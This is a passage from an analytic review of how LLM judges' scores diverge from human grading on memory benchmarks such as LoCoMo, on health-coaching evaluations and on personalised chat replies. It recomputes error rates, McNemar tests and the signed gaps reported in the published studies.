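*REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system on LoCoMo, which has 1,986 questions about ten long, artificial conversations. Its grading prompts came from Mem0, another memory system. *Cognis* adapted its prompt from the same source and calls the approach generous, because a response counts as correct if it touches on the same topic as the reference answer.

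To check the judge, Shu and colleagues graded 100 randomly chosen answers by hand.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 69 | 2 | 71 |
| People: wrong | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The judge overestimated the score by three points, giving 74% instead of 71%. It wrongly rejected two answers that were valid paraphrases, and wrongly accepted five that were incomplete lists or had mistakes about time. One would expect these false acceptances from a prompt that accepts anything on the right topic.

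The false rejection rate is 2/71, or 2.8%, and the false acceptance rate is 5/29, or 17.2%. At these rates, the judge switches from overrating systems to underrating them at a true accuracy of 0.172 / (0.172 + 0.028), or about 86%. It would give a system with a true accuracy of 95% a score of 93.2%.

The crossing point of 86%, the accuracy at which the judge's gap changes sign, is based on seven disagreements. It would be 92% with one false rejection instead of two, and 75% with four. The 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate alone runs from about 6% to 36%. We can be fairly sure that the judge is more likely to accept a bad answer than to reject a good one, but not where the crossing point is.

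All the systems that Shu and colleagues tested on LoCoMo scored below 86%, so the judge's scores were probably too high, especially for the weakest systems. Mem0 scored 49.7% and the simpler version of REMem scored 77.5%. If the judge's two error rates were the same for both systems, their true scores would be about 41% and 75%, and REMem's lead would grow from 28 points to 35.

### PersonalAI 2.0: a judge that is slightly too strict

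Menschikov and colleagues ran a much larger check and found a gap in the other direction. PersonalAI 2.0, or PAI-2, answers questions by searching a network of facts taken from documents. They compared it with a rival system, HippoRAG 2, on five question-answering benchmarks. One version of PAI-2 used each question as written, and the other rewrote it first. The judge was Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model.

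For the check, they drew 100 questions from each benchmark and took the answers of all three systems, 1,500 in total. Three people graded each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and the majority grade was used. The judge gave lower scores than the people did in 14 of the 15 comparisons (three systems on five benchmarks), but only one difference was statistically significant. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two Wikipedia articles, the judge gave the first version of PAI-2 75% and people gave it 81% (p = 0.031).

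That p-value comes from McNemar's test, which compares two sets of right-or-wrong verdicts on the same answers. The test ignores answers on which the judge and the people agree, because those answers don't affect the difference between the scores. It counts the false acceptances and false rejections among the rest. If the judge leaned neither way, each disagreement would be equally likely to be either kind. Under that assumption, the p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

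On HotpotQA, all six disagreements were false rejections. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. Six in the other direction would be just as uneven, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which matches the published figure. Five disagreements in one direction and none in the other would have given 0.063, so at least six are needed to pass the usual 5% threshold. The same test on the REMem sample, with five disagreements one way and two the other, gives a p-value of 0.45, so its three-point gap could easily be chance.

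Only the HotpotQA result was significant at the 5% level, which is weak evidence because 15 such tests can produce up to 0.75 false alarms on average when there are no real differences. Its p-value is also far above 0.0033, the threshold under a standard correction for 15 tests. The expected number of false alarms here is lower than 0.75, since ten of the comparisons had fewer than six disagreements and could not have reached significance. Given the number of disagreements in the other five, it is about 0.12.

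Menschikov and colleagues take the 14 non-significant results as support for using the judge instead of people. But tests this small could hardly have detected a bias of two or three points. Combining each system's results across the five benchmarks gives a better test, because the 500 questions are all different.

| System | Accepted by people (of 500) | Accepted by the judge | False rejections | False acceptances | McNemar p-value |
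|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 324 | 315 | 21 | 12 | 0.16 |
| PAI-2, question as it stood | 352 | 335 | 19 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| PAI-2, question rewritten | 329 | 316 | 14 | 1 | 0.001 |

The judge's strictness is very unlikely to be due to chance for either version of PAI-2, but the evidence for HippoRAG 2 is inconclusive. The two PAI-2 results are not independent, since both versions answered the same questions and one badly worded reference could have caused a false rejection in each. Over all 1,500 answers, the judge made 54 false rejections and 15 false acceptances, a signed gap of −2.6 points. Menschikov and colleagues note that the judge was slightly conservative and that their published scores may be too low.

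They add that the judge ranked the systems in the same order as people did, which is true on every benchmark in the sample. But the gaps between the systems changed. People gave the first version of PAI-2 a 5.6-point lead over HippoRAG 2, while the judge gave it a 4.0-point lead. On HotpotQA the lead shrank from six points to two. The main cause was that the judge accepted 6.8% of HippoRAG 2's wrong answers but only 1.4% of PAI-2's. In the full experiment, which only the judge graded, the two systems tied on HotpotQA. People might have put PAI-2 ahead, though a six-point lead on 100 questions could also be due to chance.

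### MemSIF: errors that cancel out

In *MemSIF*, Luo, Xu and Yang (2026) found almost no gap between GPT-4o's scores and human scores. GPT-4o judged 11 memory systems on LoCoMo and a similar benchmark, LongMemEval-S. Two people then graded a sample of 440 answers, 20 from each system on each benchmark, and settled their differences by discussion. Compared with their final verdicts, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 16 answers and wrongly accepted 15, so its average score was 0.2 points too low. It agreed with those verdicts on 93.0% of the answers, slightly less than the 95.5% on which the two people had agreed before their discussion.

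Most of the disagreements concerned answers that were partly correct or expressed the right meaning indirectly. Much the same kinds of answer were misjudged in REMem, but here the errors were balanced. The instructions may explain some of the difference. Luo and colleagues told GPT-4o to accept an answer only if it addressed the question directly and was consistent with the essential information in the reference, which is stricter than asking whether it touches on the same topic. The judge models and the systems also differed, so we can't isolate the effect of the prompt by comparing the two studies.

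Disagreements that balance out overall can still skew the scores of individual systems. Agreement with people ranged from 87.5% to 97.5% across systems. With 40 answers per system, the lower figure means five disagreements. If all five went the same way, that system's score in the sample would be off by 12.5 points. MemSIF's narrowest lead over its strongest rival was 2.29 points, so even a much smaller imbalance between two systems could matter.

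### How a judge can be lenient and still reject more than it accepts

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still give models scores that are well off, as Thakur and colleagues found in a trivia experiment. The experiment is now two years old, and its judges are long out of date. The researchers had nine models answer 400 questions from TriviaQA and compared human verdicts with those of 11 LLM judges and two simple text-matching rules. The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, gave the models scores up to five points away from the human ones. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers were over ten points off.

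The judges that agreed best with people made more false rejections than false acceptances. Yet Thakur and colleagues also concluded, using a simple model, that most judges lean towards leniency. In the model, a judge recognises the right verdict with probability P and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability L. It rejects a correct answer only when it guesses and the guess is "incorrect", so the false rejection rate is (1 − P)(1 − L). The false acceptance rate is (1 − P)L. For GPT-4 Turbo, P was 0.87 and L was 0.69, which gives a false rejection rate of about 4% and a false acceptance rate of about 9%.

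On a system that is right 80% of the time, a judge with these rates would still make more false rejections than false acceptances, because correct answers outnumber wrong ones four to one. In this model, the two kinds of error balance when the system's accuracy equals L, so GPT-4 Turbo would underrate any system that was right more than 69% of the time.

Incomplete answers were the hardest for the judges to catch. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the wrong answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were not specific enough. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs, and the human standard did not accept "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers or full names. That standard is arguably too strict, and if so, some of the judge's false acceptances were reasonable.

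Thakur and colleagues also gave the judges exact copies of the reference answers, and several judges rejected some of them. When every response was just "Yes" or "Sure", some judges accepted a large number, notably Llama 2 70B, which had agreed fairly well with people on real answers. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that an answer unrelated to the question might lead a judge to grade the reference instead.

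A much cruder method can be enough if the aim is only to rank systems. One of the text-matching rules accepted a response only if it contained a reference answer word for word. Its results for single answers often differed from human judgments, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, because it made similar errors on every model.

### When the reference answer is wrong

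None of these checks would reliably reveal a mistake in the reference answers. In both PersonalAI 2.0 and MemSIF, the human graders saw the same reference as the judge. If that reference was wrong, they would probably have rejected a correct answer too, and the study would have counted this as agreement. A judge can therefore agree with people on nearly every answer and the published score can still be too low.

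*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.4% of LoCoMo's reference answers are wrong, and mentions similar reports about LongMemEval. It also argues that many LoCoMo questions test reasoning more than memory. One reference answer, "Middle-class or wealthy", is a guess about a person that a sensible reader of the conversation might not share.

*Mnemosyne* (2025) describes a question about what John's degree might be in. The reference answer lists political science, public administration and public affairs. The Mnemosyne memory system answered "Mechanical Engineering" and the judge marked it wrong, but the system's developers checked the conversation and found good support for that answer. They reviewed several other rejected answers to questions of this type and considered many of them better than the reference answers. They had an interest in that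 conclusion, since every overturned verdict would raise their own system's score.

Some of the faults are in the scoring code. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) examined a widely shared LoCoMo scoring program that uses text matching instead of an LLM judge. For 446 of the questions, the conversation does not contain the answer, so the system should decline to give one. The reference is blank for 444 of these, and the program marks every response to them wrong, so even a perfect system could score no more than 78% on the full set. Many researchers leave these questions out, as Luo and colleagues did, so "LoCoMo" scores from different papers may not be comparable.

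*Route to Remember* (2026) estimates how often such faults cause apparent failures. It examines 97 questions about stored conversations that all five tested memory methods appeared to fail. In 53% of cases, the methods were wrong. In 34%, the evidence cited for the reference answer was insufficient to derive it. In another 11%, a response contained the reference answer word for word, but the judge still marked it wrong. Thakur and colleagues had deliberately provoked the same error two years earlier.

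These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty references are concentrated among the questions that every method fails. For the same reason, wrong references matter more as systems improve. Suppose that 64 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, in line with the estimate for LoCoMo, and that the judge always grades by the reference. A system that is right half the time has 32 correct answers marked wrong, which is 6% of its apparent failures. A system that is right 95% of the time has about 61 correct answers marked wrong and makes only 50 real mistakes. Its published score is 89%, and most of the failures its developers might try to fix are errors in the benchmark.

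## Health coaching from personal data: expert case studies beside automatic raters

Health coaching has no answer key, because good advice depends on the person. Someone who sleeps six hours a night may need an earlier bedtime, but a night-shift worker who sleeps the same amount may need quite different advice. To test such advice, Google researchers collected expert answers to hundreds of real cases. They used the cases to train and test the Personal Health Large Language Model (PH-LLM), a version of Google's Gemini that gives advice based on fitness tracker data. *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2024) describes the cases and an automatic rater trained to imitate the experts. *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents the model in *Nature Medicine*.

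### A month of data and an expert's answer

The 857 cases, 507 on sleep and 350 on fitness, come from anonymised records of people who agreed to let their data be used for research. A sleep case gives the person's age and gender and up to 29 days of bedtimes, waking times, sleep stages and naps. A fitness case covers 30 days of training, sleep and heart measurements. It also includes synthetic comments, generated by a language model, on how tired or sore the person feels.

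Six sleep specialists and seven athletic trainers wrote the answers. A sleep answer explains what the data show, suggests likely causes and recommends changes. A fitness answer ends with a score for how ready the person is to exercise that day. For 757 of the cases, the experts revised drafts by Gemini, and the researchers used these cases to develop PH-LLM. For the other 100, the experts wrote their answers from scratch so that the models could be compared fairly with humans.

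The rubric has 15 questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Twelve apply to each section of an answer. They cover, for example, whether the section cites all the important data, draws the important interpretations (which count as personalisation in the rubric), and avoids assumptions about the person. The other three rate the whole case for potential harm, readability and overall quality. For each of the 100 test cases, an expert who had not written the human answer graded it alongside those from PH-LLM and Gemini Ultra 1.0, the model PH-LLM was built on.

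On sleep, the experts' answers averaged 4.75, PH-LLM's 4.61 and Gemini's 4.51. On fitness, neither model's average differed reliably from the experts'. PH-LLM received the top score of 5 in 73% of its sleep ratings, which leaves little room for a judge to be too lenient. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would match those 73%, overestimate PH-LLM's average by only 0.39 points, and erase the experts' 0.14-point lead over PH-LLM.

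### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

Cosentino's team built their judge from an earlier round of ratings on 50 cases in each field. They fine-tuned Gemini Pro 1.0, a smaller and now outdated model, on the ratings of 38 cases and kept 12 for testing. Each training example contained a summary of the person's data, one section of an answer, and one rubric question with its five options. The model was trained to produce the option the expert had chosen. To grade a new answer, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each option and took the most probable one.

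The researchers compared judges trained on all the experts' ratings with judges trained on only one expert's ratings, using either the expert whose scores varied least or the one whose scores varied most.

| Judge | Rank correlation, fitness | Weighted kappa, fitness | Rank correlation, sleep | Weighted kappa, sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.242 | 0.223 |
| Trained on all experts | 0.280 | 0.152 | 0.341 | 0.347 |
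| Trained on the least varied expert | 0.284 | 0.142 | 0.333 | 0.321 |
| Trained on the most varied expert | 0.305 | 0.320 | 0.368 | 0.389 |

Training raised the rank correlation with the experts every time. According to the paper, it also improved the other measures, but on fitness, weighted kappa fell for two of the three trained judges. One possible reason is that a judge trained mostly on top scores learns to give top scores almost every time. Kappa can then be low even if the few lower scores go to the right cases. Training on an expert who used more of the scale would make this less likely.

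Even the best correlations, 0.305 and 0.368, are low. Cosentino and colleagues report that the best judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but they show agreement between experts only in charts, for each pair of experts. They give no figure for how far the judge's scores were above or below human scores. The judge's average scores also appear only in charts, which show that it ranked the experts and the two models much as people did. The published results do not depend on how high or low the judge scored, because the researchers used it only to help choose which versions of PH-LLM to send to the experts.

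The judge was faster than the experts. A single copy of the judge took 27.5 minutes to grade all the answers to a fitness case, while the experts who did most of the grading took 44.7 minutes. The difference was smaller on sleep cases, which took the judge 24.7 minutes and those experts 26.8. The judge's time fell to less than half a minute when a separate copy graded each section and question.

A later Google project reached much closer agreement on a narrower task. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating model assigns work to three other language models, which act as a data analyst, a health expert and a coach. One of the project's automatic raters graded plans for analysing a user's data, such as how to find out whether the user is getting fitter. Its rubric has 26 items, including whether the plan sets a suitable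 period and checks for missing data, and deducts points for each fault. Data scientists graded 141 plans, and on those kept for testing, the rater's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.838 with theirs.

This figure doesn't show whether the judge scored higher or lower than human raters either, because the version of the intraclass correlation that Heydari and colleagues used ignores any constant difference between raters, as an ordinary correlation does. The judge gave the system's plans 75.6% on average and plain Gemini's 53.7%, but both scores could be too high or too low.

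### Users and experts agree on the winner but not on the margin

Heydari's team collected ratings of the complete system from users and experts. Forty-five people talked with three systems without knowing which was which. Each played a real Fitbit user with a health profile similar to their own, so their ratings approximate first-person ratings. Three health coaches then read the conversations and ranked the systems.

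| System | Users' first choice | Experts' first choice | Experts' average quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal health agent | 46.7% | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| The same three specialists, answering separately | 28.9% | 20.7% | 64.3% |
| A single agent | 24.4% | 12.6% | 54.4% |

Users and experts ranked the systems in the same order, but the experts saw much larger differences between them. Across all comparisons with the two rivals, the personal health agent led by an average of 4.6% in the users' ratings and 17.1% in the experts'. The automatic raters only scored analysis plans and checked whether suggested diagnoses matched the real ones. They did not score these conversations, so we can't tell whether a judge would have ranked the systems the same way.

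Experts and users differed more in a separate test of the coach. Thirty-one users discussed a health concern of their choice with the coach and with plain Gemini, and three experts read the transcripts. The experts preferred the coach on empowerment (building trust and helping people find their own solutions) in 69.9% of comparisons, while the users preferred it in 48.4%.

Heydari and colleagues argue that users may not notice whether a coach is applying proven techniques correctly. That is plausible, but the experts had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the coach's design, including its emphasis on empowerment, so they were grading it by standards they had helped to set. The coach's overall lead over plain Gemini was 10.2% in the experts' ratings and 3.5% in the users', so a judge that matched the experts perfectly would report a lead nearly three times as large as one that matched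 the users.

### What an expert sees in a personal case

One of PH-LLM's sleep cases concerns a man in his early twenties. His bedtimes ranged from 4:10 pm to 6:22 am, he averaged about six hours of sleep, and he took four naps of around two hours each. PH-LLM recommended sleeping from 11:30 pm to 7:15 am to suit his current work schedule, but the data did not include his working hours. His bedtimes could mean that he works shifts. In interviews after the study, the experts gave a regular bedtime for a shift worker as an example of unreasonable advice.

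The naps are ambiguous too. PH-LLM suggested that they could be a sign of insufficient sleep drive, the pressure to sleep that builds up while a person is awake. One sleep expert explained that some people nap so much that they are not tired at night, while others nap because their nights are too short and their sleep drive is high. The expert found it hard to distinguish the two using only tracker data, and a coach would normally ask the person.

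The rubric covers part of this. A rater could mark the answer down for assuming a work schedule, but the rubric has no question about whether the person could realistically follow the advice. The experts found recommendations the hardest section to write and grade for this reason. A judge that applied the rubric faithfully could overrate accurate advice that the person cannot use.

Experts also read the case as a whole. One described liking a section and then finding that the next one contradicted it. Such contradictions led to low overall scores for cases whose individual sections had scored well. The judge's prompt included only one section at a time, so the judge could not have detected contradictions between sections.

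Warnings that an answer leaves out are another weak point. Some of the experts' concerns about harm were about things PH-LLM had failed to mention, such as too little sleep or a loss of fitness from training less. But the rubric's question on harm asks whether the answer contains harmful information, so a missing warning might not affect that score. (It could still cost marks under the question on important interpretations.)

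### Colonoscopy advice: judges that report too many errors

Missing information was the most common error in a study of language models' advice on preparing for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Patients have to change their diet and take medicines at set times, and hospitals often postpone the procedure because patients have not prepared correctly. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had language models play both the patient and the coach. Medically trained raters checked the coach's answers against the hospital's instructions and accepted an answer only if they found no errors. Four LLM judges checked the answers too, using the same instructions and examples of typical errors.

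The researchers compared the judges with the human verdicts on 252 answers from 50 dialogues. They report precision, the share of the answers a judge flagged that really were wrong, and recall, the share of the wrong answers that the judge flagged. Dividing one by the other shows the direction of the judge's error:

recall / precision = (errors found / true errors) / (errors found / answers flagged) = answers flagged / true errors

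If the result is above 1, the judge flags more answers than people consider wrong, so the system's score is too low. A judge can therefore miss many errors and still underestimate quality if its false alarms outnumber its misses.

The published table also contains a mistake. All four judges graded the same answers, so the number of true errors must be the same for each. We can work it out from the judge's wrong verdicts, which are the errors it missed plus its false alarms:

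true errors = wrong verdicts / (1 + recall / precision − 2 × recall)

| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Precision | Recall | Recall / precision | Implied true errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.22 | 40 |
| o3 | 39 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.14 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.04 | 40 |

Three judges' scores imply 40 true errors, but Llama's imply 64. Swapping Llama's precision and recall also gives 40, so the two figures are almost certainly in the wrong columns. With that correction, we can reconstruct the counts for every judge. People accepted 212 of the 252 answers, or 84.1%.

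| Judge | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | Judged score | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (corrected) | 25 | 15 | 38 | 75.0% | −9.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 80.6% | −3.6 |
| o3 | 23 | 17 | 22 | 82.1% | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 83.7% | −0.4 |

All four judges underestimated the coaches, although only Llama's gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. Llama was the harshest judge, but the uncorrected table would make it look like the only lenient one. DeepSeek-R1 had almost no gap, but only because its 18 false alarms and 17 missed errors nearly cancelled out.

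Some of the false alarms were real errors that the experts chose to overlook. In one answer, the coach wrongly described Tylenol as a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug, which DeepSeek-R1 flagged. The experts let it pass because the drugs that matter for safety here are blood thinners such as warfarin. In another, the coach did not say that instant ramen must be made with low-fibre noodles, which the experts thought unimportant because most instant ramen already uses them. Part of the gap therefore reflects a stricter reading of the instructions, and a layperson who graded some of the dialogues was similarly strict. DeepSeek-R1 also rejected a few answers that were factually correct.

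### The best coaches' errors were the hardest to catch

Kaumenova and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 to grade all 250 dialogues from each coach. People had graded 50 dialogues from each of four coaches, and the researchers also tested how many of the wrong answers in those dialogues DeepSeek-R1 would catch.

| Coach | Accepted by people (50 dialogues) | Accepted by the judge (250 dialogues) | Wrong answers caught by the judge |
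|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 68.1% | 61.8% | 53 of 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1% | 81.1% | 23 of 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.8% | 88.9% | 8 of 23 |
| o3 | 93.5% | 90.7% | 3 of 15 |

The judge ranked the coaches in the same order as people did. Its scores were lower than theirs for three coaches and higher for Llama. The judge graded five times as many dialogues, so these differences are only rough estimates of how much higher or lower it scores than people do, and sampling error alone could account for most of them.

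The judge caught 66% of the weakest coach's wrong answers but only 20% of the strongest coach's. Because its false acceptance rate varied between systems, a single correction for all of them would be unreliable. When the researchers used the judge as a safety filter, replacing every answer it flagged with advice to contact the hospital, the number of o3's answers with harmful errors fell only from 10 to 9.

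Most of the errors the judge reported for o3 were probably false alarms, if the sample that people checked is typical. The judge rejected 9.3% of o3's answers in the full set, but in that sample only 3 of o3's 231 answers (1.3%) were both wrong by the human standard and rejected by the judge.

The judge's scores for whole dialogues are harder to trust. According to the paper, DeepSeek-R1 found no errors in 60% of Mistral Large's dialogues, while people found no errors in only 18%. But the judge rejected 477 of Mistral's answers, which would all have to come from the other 100 dialogues. At an average of five answers each, those dialogues would contain only about 500 answers, so the judge would have to have rejected nearly all of them. In the human sample, 80 wrong answers were spread over 41 dialogues, or about two per dialogue. The 60% figure is therefore probably a counting mistake.

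### Indian health questions: near-perfect scores from judges

LLM judges were too lenient in a study of everyday health questions in India. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Many describe personal circumstances, such as those of a person with diabetes who does not want to take tablets. Three models answered the questions. Then 23 native speakers and two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They had no reference answers or official instructions to check against.

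The judges' average scores were close to the maximum and higher than people's on all four criteria, so the signed gap is positive, though the averages appear only in charts. Relative to their average, people's scores were about four times as spread out as the judges'. The correlation between judges and people was about 0.13, compared with about 0.40 between the two judges. The judges' near-perfect scores partly explain the low correlation with people, because they leave little variation to compare with anyone else's scores.

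The evaluators also chose between pairs of answers, so the judges could not give every answer top marks. All of them ranked Llama 3.1 last, but people preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Like the people, Sarvam-M preferred Qwen3 when it acted as a judge, even over its own answers. A judge that is too lenient can therefore also choose a different winner than people do.

The human raters were not clinicians, and they graded accuracy from general knowledge. Their lower scores are good evidence that the answers suited people like them less well than the judges' scores implied, but weak evidence of medical mistakes. Hamna and colleagues wanted this community view. They chose not to write standard answers, partly because the questions depend so much on personal and local circumstances.

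### Choosing a judge without human scores

The two judges in the Indian study agreed with each other much better than with people, which is a problem for any attempt to choose judges by comparing them with one another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to choose judges for a coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. The researchers wanted a judge that could run on a university's own computers, and to narrow down the candidates before asking busy experts to grade anything.

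The researchers trained two small models as coaches, each on three amounts of data, and had five judges score the responses on seven measures. Two judges were commercial models and three could run locally. The researchers first looked for missing or constant scores, then checked whether each local judge agreed with the commercial judges about as well as those two agreed with each other. A local judge passed on a measure if the test detected no difference between these levels of agreement, and it needed to pass on at least four of the seven measures. Two local judges passed on six. In further checks, the researchers found no evidence that any judge favoured models from its own family.

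The screening showed that some responses from one of the coaches had been cut short, which partly explained that coach's lower scores. One commercial judge also flagged invented facts that no other judge confirmed. It would take an expert to tell whether that judge was raising false alarms or the other four were missing real errors.

The pass rule is also weak when the sample is small, because differences are harder to detect and a judge is more likely to pass. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not prove that two judges are equivalent, and that judges can agree because they share a bias. The researchers have not yet carried out the planned final stage, in which experts will grade the responses without seeing the judges' scores.

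## Personalised chat replies: good ones underrated, showy ones overrated

A chatbot that remembers its users can adapt a reply to their job, their budget or their taste for short answers. To score this ability, a judge has to decide whether a reply suits a particular person, which is harder than deciding whether it is good in general. In several 2026 studies that compare LLM judges with people on this task, the LLM judges tend to underrate replies that suit the user and overrate replies that only look personal.

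### The same winner, different scores

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of replies to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came from a different person, with a rubric listing what that person wanted from the answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two replies to each question, one that met the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. Five annotators split the pairs between them and rated how well each reply met the rubric. The judge, an open model, Qwen2.5 32B, scored the replies against the same rubric. The table shows both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

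| Replies | People | Judge | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to meet the rubric | 0.97 | 0.86 | −0.11 |
| Written to avoid the rubric | 0.12 | 0.39 | +0.27 |
| All | 0.545 | 0.625 | +0.08 |

Ma and colleagues describe the judge as slightly conservative, but that is true only of the good replies. Over all the replies it was too lenient, and the overall pattern is scale compression, as in some of the essay tests. Regression to the mean can explain little of it here, because the two groups differ in the instructions Gemini followed and not in the scores people gave. (People did have some influence on the groups, since the annotators sent 156 pairs back for rewriting.)

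The compression hardly affects win rates. People preferred the reply that met the rubric in 2,827 pairs and called the other three ties. The judge preferred it in 2,759 pairs, called 62 ties and chose the other reply in nine. If a tie counts as half a win, the replies that met the rubric have a win rate of 99.9% according to people and 98.6% according to the judge. People and the judge gave the same verdict in 97.5% of pairs.

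The judge's errors affect an absolute score much more. If one chatbot gives 90% of its users the good kind of reply and the rest the poor kind, and a second gives each kind to half its users, people would score the first 0.885 on average and the second 0.545. The judge would score them 0.813 and 0.625, underrating the first, overrating the second and shrinking the difference from 0.34 to 0.19. The judge's average matches the human one only for a chatbot that gives about 71% of its users the good kind of reply.

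The agreement on winners is also close to a best case. The researchers made the two replies in each pair as different as they could, and they gave the judge a rubric describing exactly what the user wanted. Outside a benchmark, users rarely write down what they want from every answer. Gemini 3 Flash picked the intended reply in 98% to 99% of pairs when it had the rubric and some of the user's earlier questions, but in only 72% to 76%, depending on the subject, without the rubric.

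### Real conversations and three crowd workers

Zhang, Liu and August (2026) set a harder test in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They took 550 conversations between 50 real users and ChatGPT from the public WildChat collection, and divided personalisation into three stages. The system must first extract facts about the user from past conversations, then decide which of them matter for a new request, and finally write a reply that uses them. Crowd workers checked each stage.

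In the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B listed lasting facts about each user, and three workers judged whether the conversations supported them. The workers also checked facts from the kind of artificial conversations that most personalisation benchmarks use. They found problems with an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations compared with those from artificial ones. Just over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as a claim that a user was learning French, based on one request for a translation.

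In the second stage, the facts were paired with 41 new requests, and workers and five language models judged whether each fact should affect the reply. Each worker answered yes for about 20% of the pairs, and each model for between 40% and 60%. Before the researchers retrained it, one small model marked a user's creativity as a reason to change the answer to a factual question about music theory. As with the Indian health questions, the models agreed with one another more than with people. The average kappa was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between workers and 0.30 between a worker and a model.

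In the third stage, the same five models wrote a generic and a personalised reply to each request. They received only the facts that most of the workers had considered relevant, so mistakes from the earlier stages should not have harmed the replies. The workers and the models then compared the two replies without labels. For each relevant fact, they gave a score from 1 (strongly prefer the generic reply) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one), with 3 as neutral. The workers gave 1,101 such scores. In 54.6% of cases their average was 3 or lower, meaning they found the personalised reply no better than the generic one.

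| Rater | Average score | Signed gap | Lead over neutral, relative to people's | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.176 | | 1 | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.409 | +0.23 | 2.3 | 0.111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.428 | +0.25 | 2.4 | 0.362 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.487 | +0.31 | 2.8 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.523 | +0.35 | 3.0 | 0.312 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.019 | +0.84 | 5.8 | 0.376 |

Every judge overestimated the benefit of personalisation. The benefit is the score's distance from 3 on a five-point scale, which was only 0.176 in people's ratings, so even the small gaps between most judges and people are large by comparison. Gemma, the most accurate judge here, more than doubled the benefit, and Llama made it nearly six times as large. A developer relying on Llama would conclude that personalisation clearly improves replies, when the workers saw almost no improvement. Because the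 score compares two replies, the judges also underrated the generic ones.

Llama had the largest gap but also the highest correlation with people, so it came closest to their ordering of the replies. Gemma had the smallest gap and the lowest correlation. Zhang and colleagues write that the commercial judges correlated better with people than the open ones did, but in their results Llama, an open model, scored slightly higher than Claude on this measure.

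The workers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.325 on average, so a judge's correlation of 0.376 is less poor than it seems. A judge does have an easier target, because it is compared with the average of three workers' scores, which removes some of the chance variation. By a standard formula, a fourth worker of the same kind would correlate at about 0.44 with that average. The best judges were not far below that level, but Qwen and Gemma were well below it. Small models that the researchers trained on the workers' scores reached only about 0.3.

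The workers judged on behalf of strangers, from a list of facts about them, and the users themselves might have valued the personalised replies more or less than the workers did. Zhang's group says that ideally the person receiving a reply should judge it.

### Naming a trait aloud

Some replies sound personal because they begin with a phrase such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but then give the advice that anyone would have received. Zhang's group suspected that judges reward these phrases. They had GPT-5.4 identify the replies that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, then compared each rater's average score for those replies with that for the others.

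Several of the open judges scored replies higher when they named a trait. The human workers' scores barely changed, with a difference of 0.03 points, and GPT-5.4 was close to them at −0.07. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked such replies down by 0.39. The paper suggests that users may find these phrases robotic or intrusive, which would justify a penalty, but the workers' scores support neither a penalty nor a bonus.

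A judge can be too lenient on average and still be too harsh on a particular style. Claude's scores were 0.25 points too high on average, but relative to human scores, they were 0.42 points lower for replies that named a trait than for other replies. If fewer than about 40% of all the replies named a trait, Claude must have scored those replies below the human level on average and the rest above it.

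Models that named a trait more often in their own replies also tended to reward such replies more as judges. Claude had the lowest rate of the five, naming a trait in 5% of its replies. The rank correlation was 0.90, which with five models means that the two orders differed only by one swap between neighbours. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time, so the link is suggestive but not established. If it is real, a model that judges a contest in which it also competes will tend to favour its own style.

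A preference for showy phrases cannot explain all of the overrating. GPT-5.4 did not give replies higher scores for such phrases and Claude gave lower ones, yet both still scored personalised replies too high on average. In the second stage, the models labelled two or three times as many facts relevant as people did, so they may also give higher scores to replies that use those facts.

### Appropriate replies marked as errors

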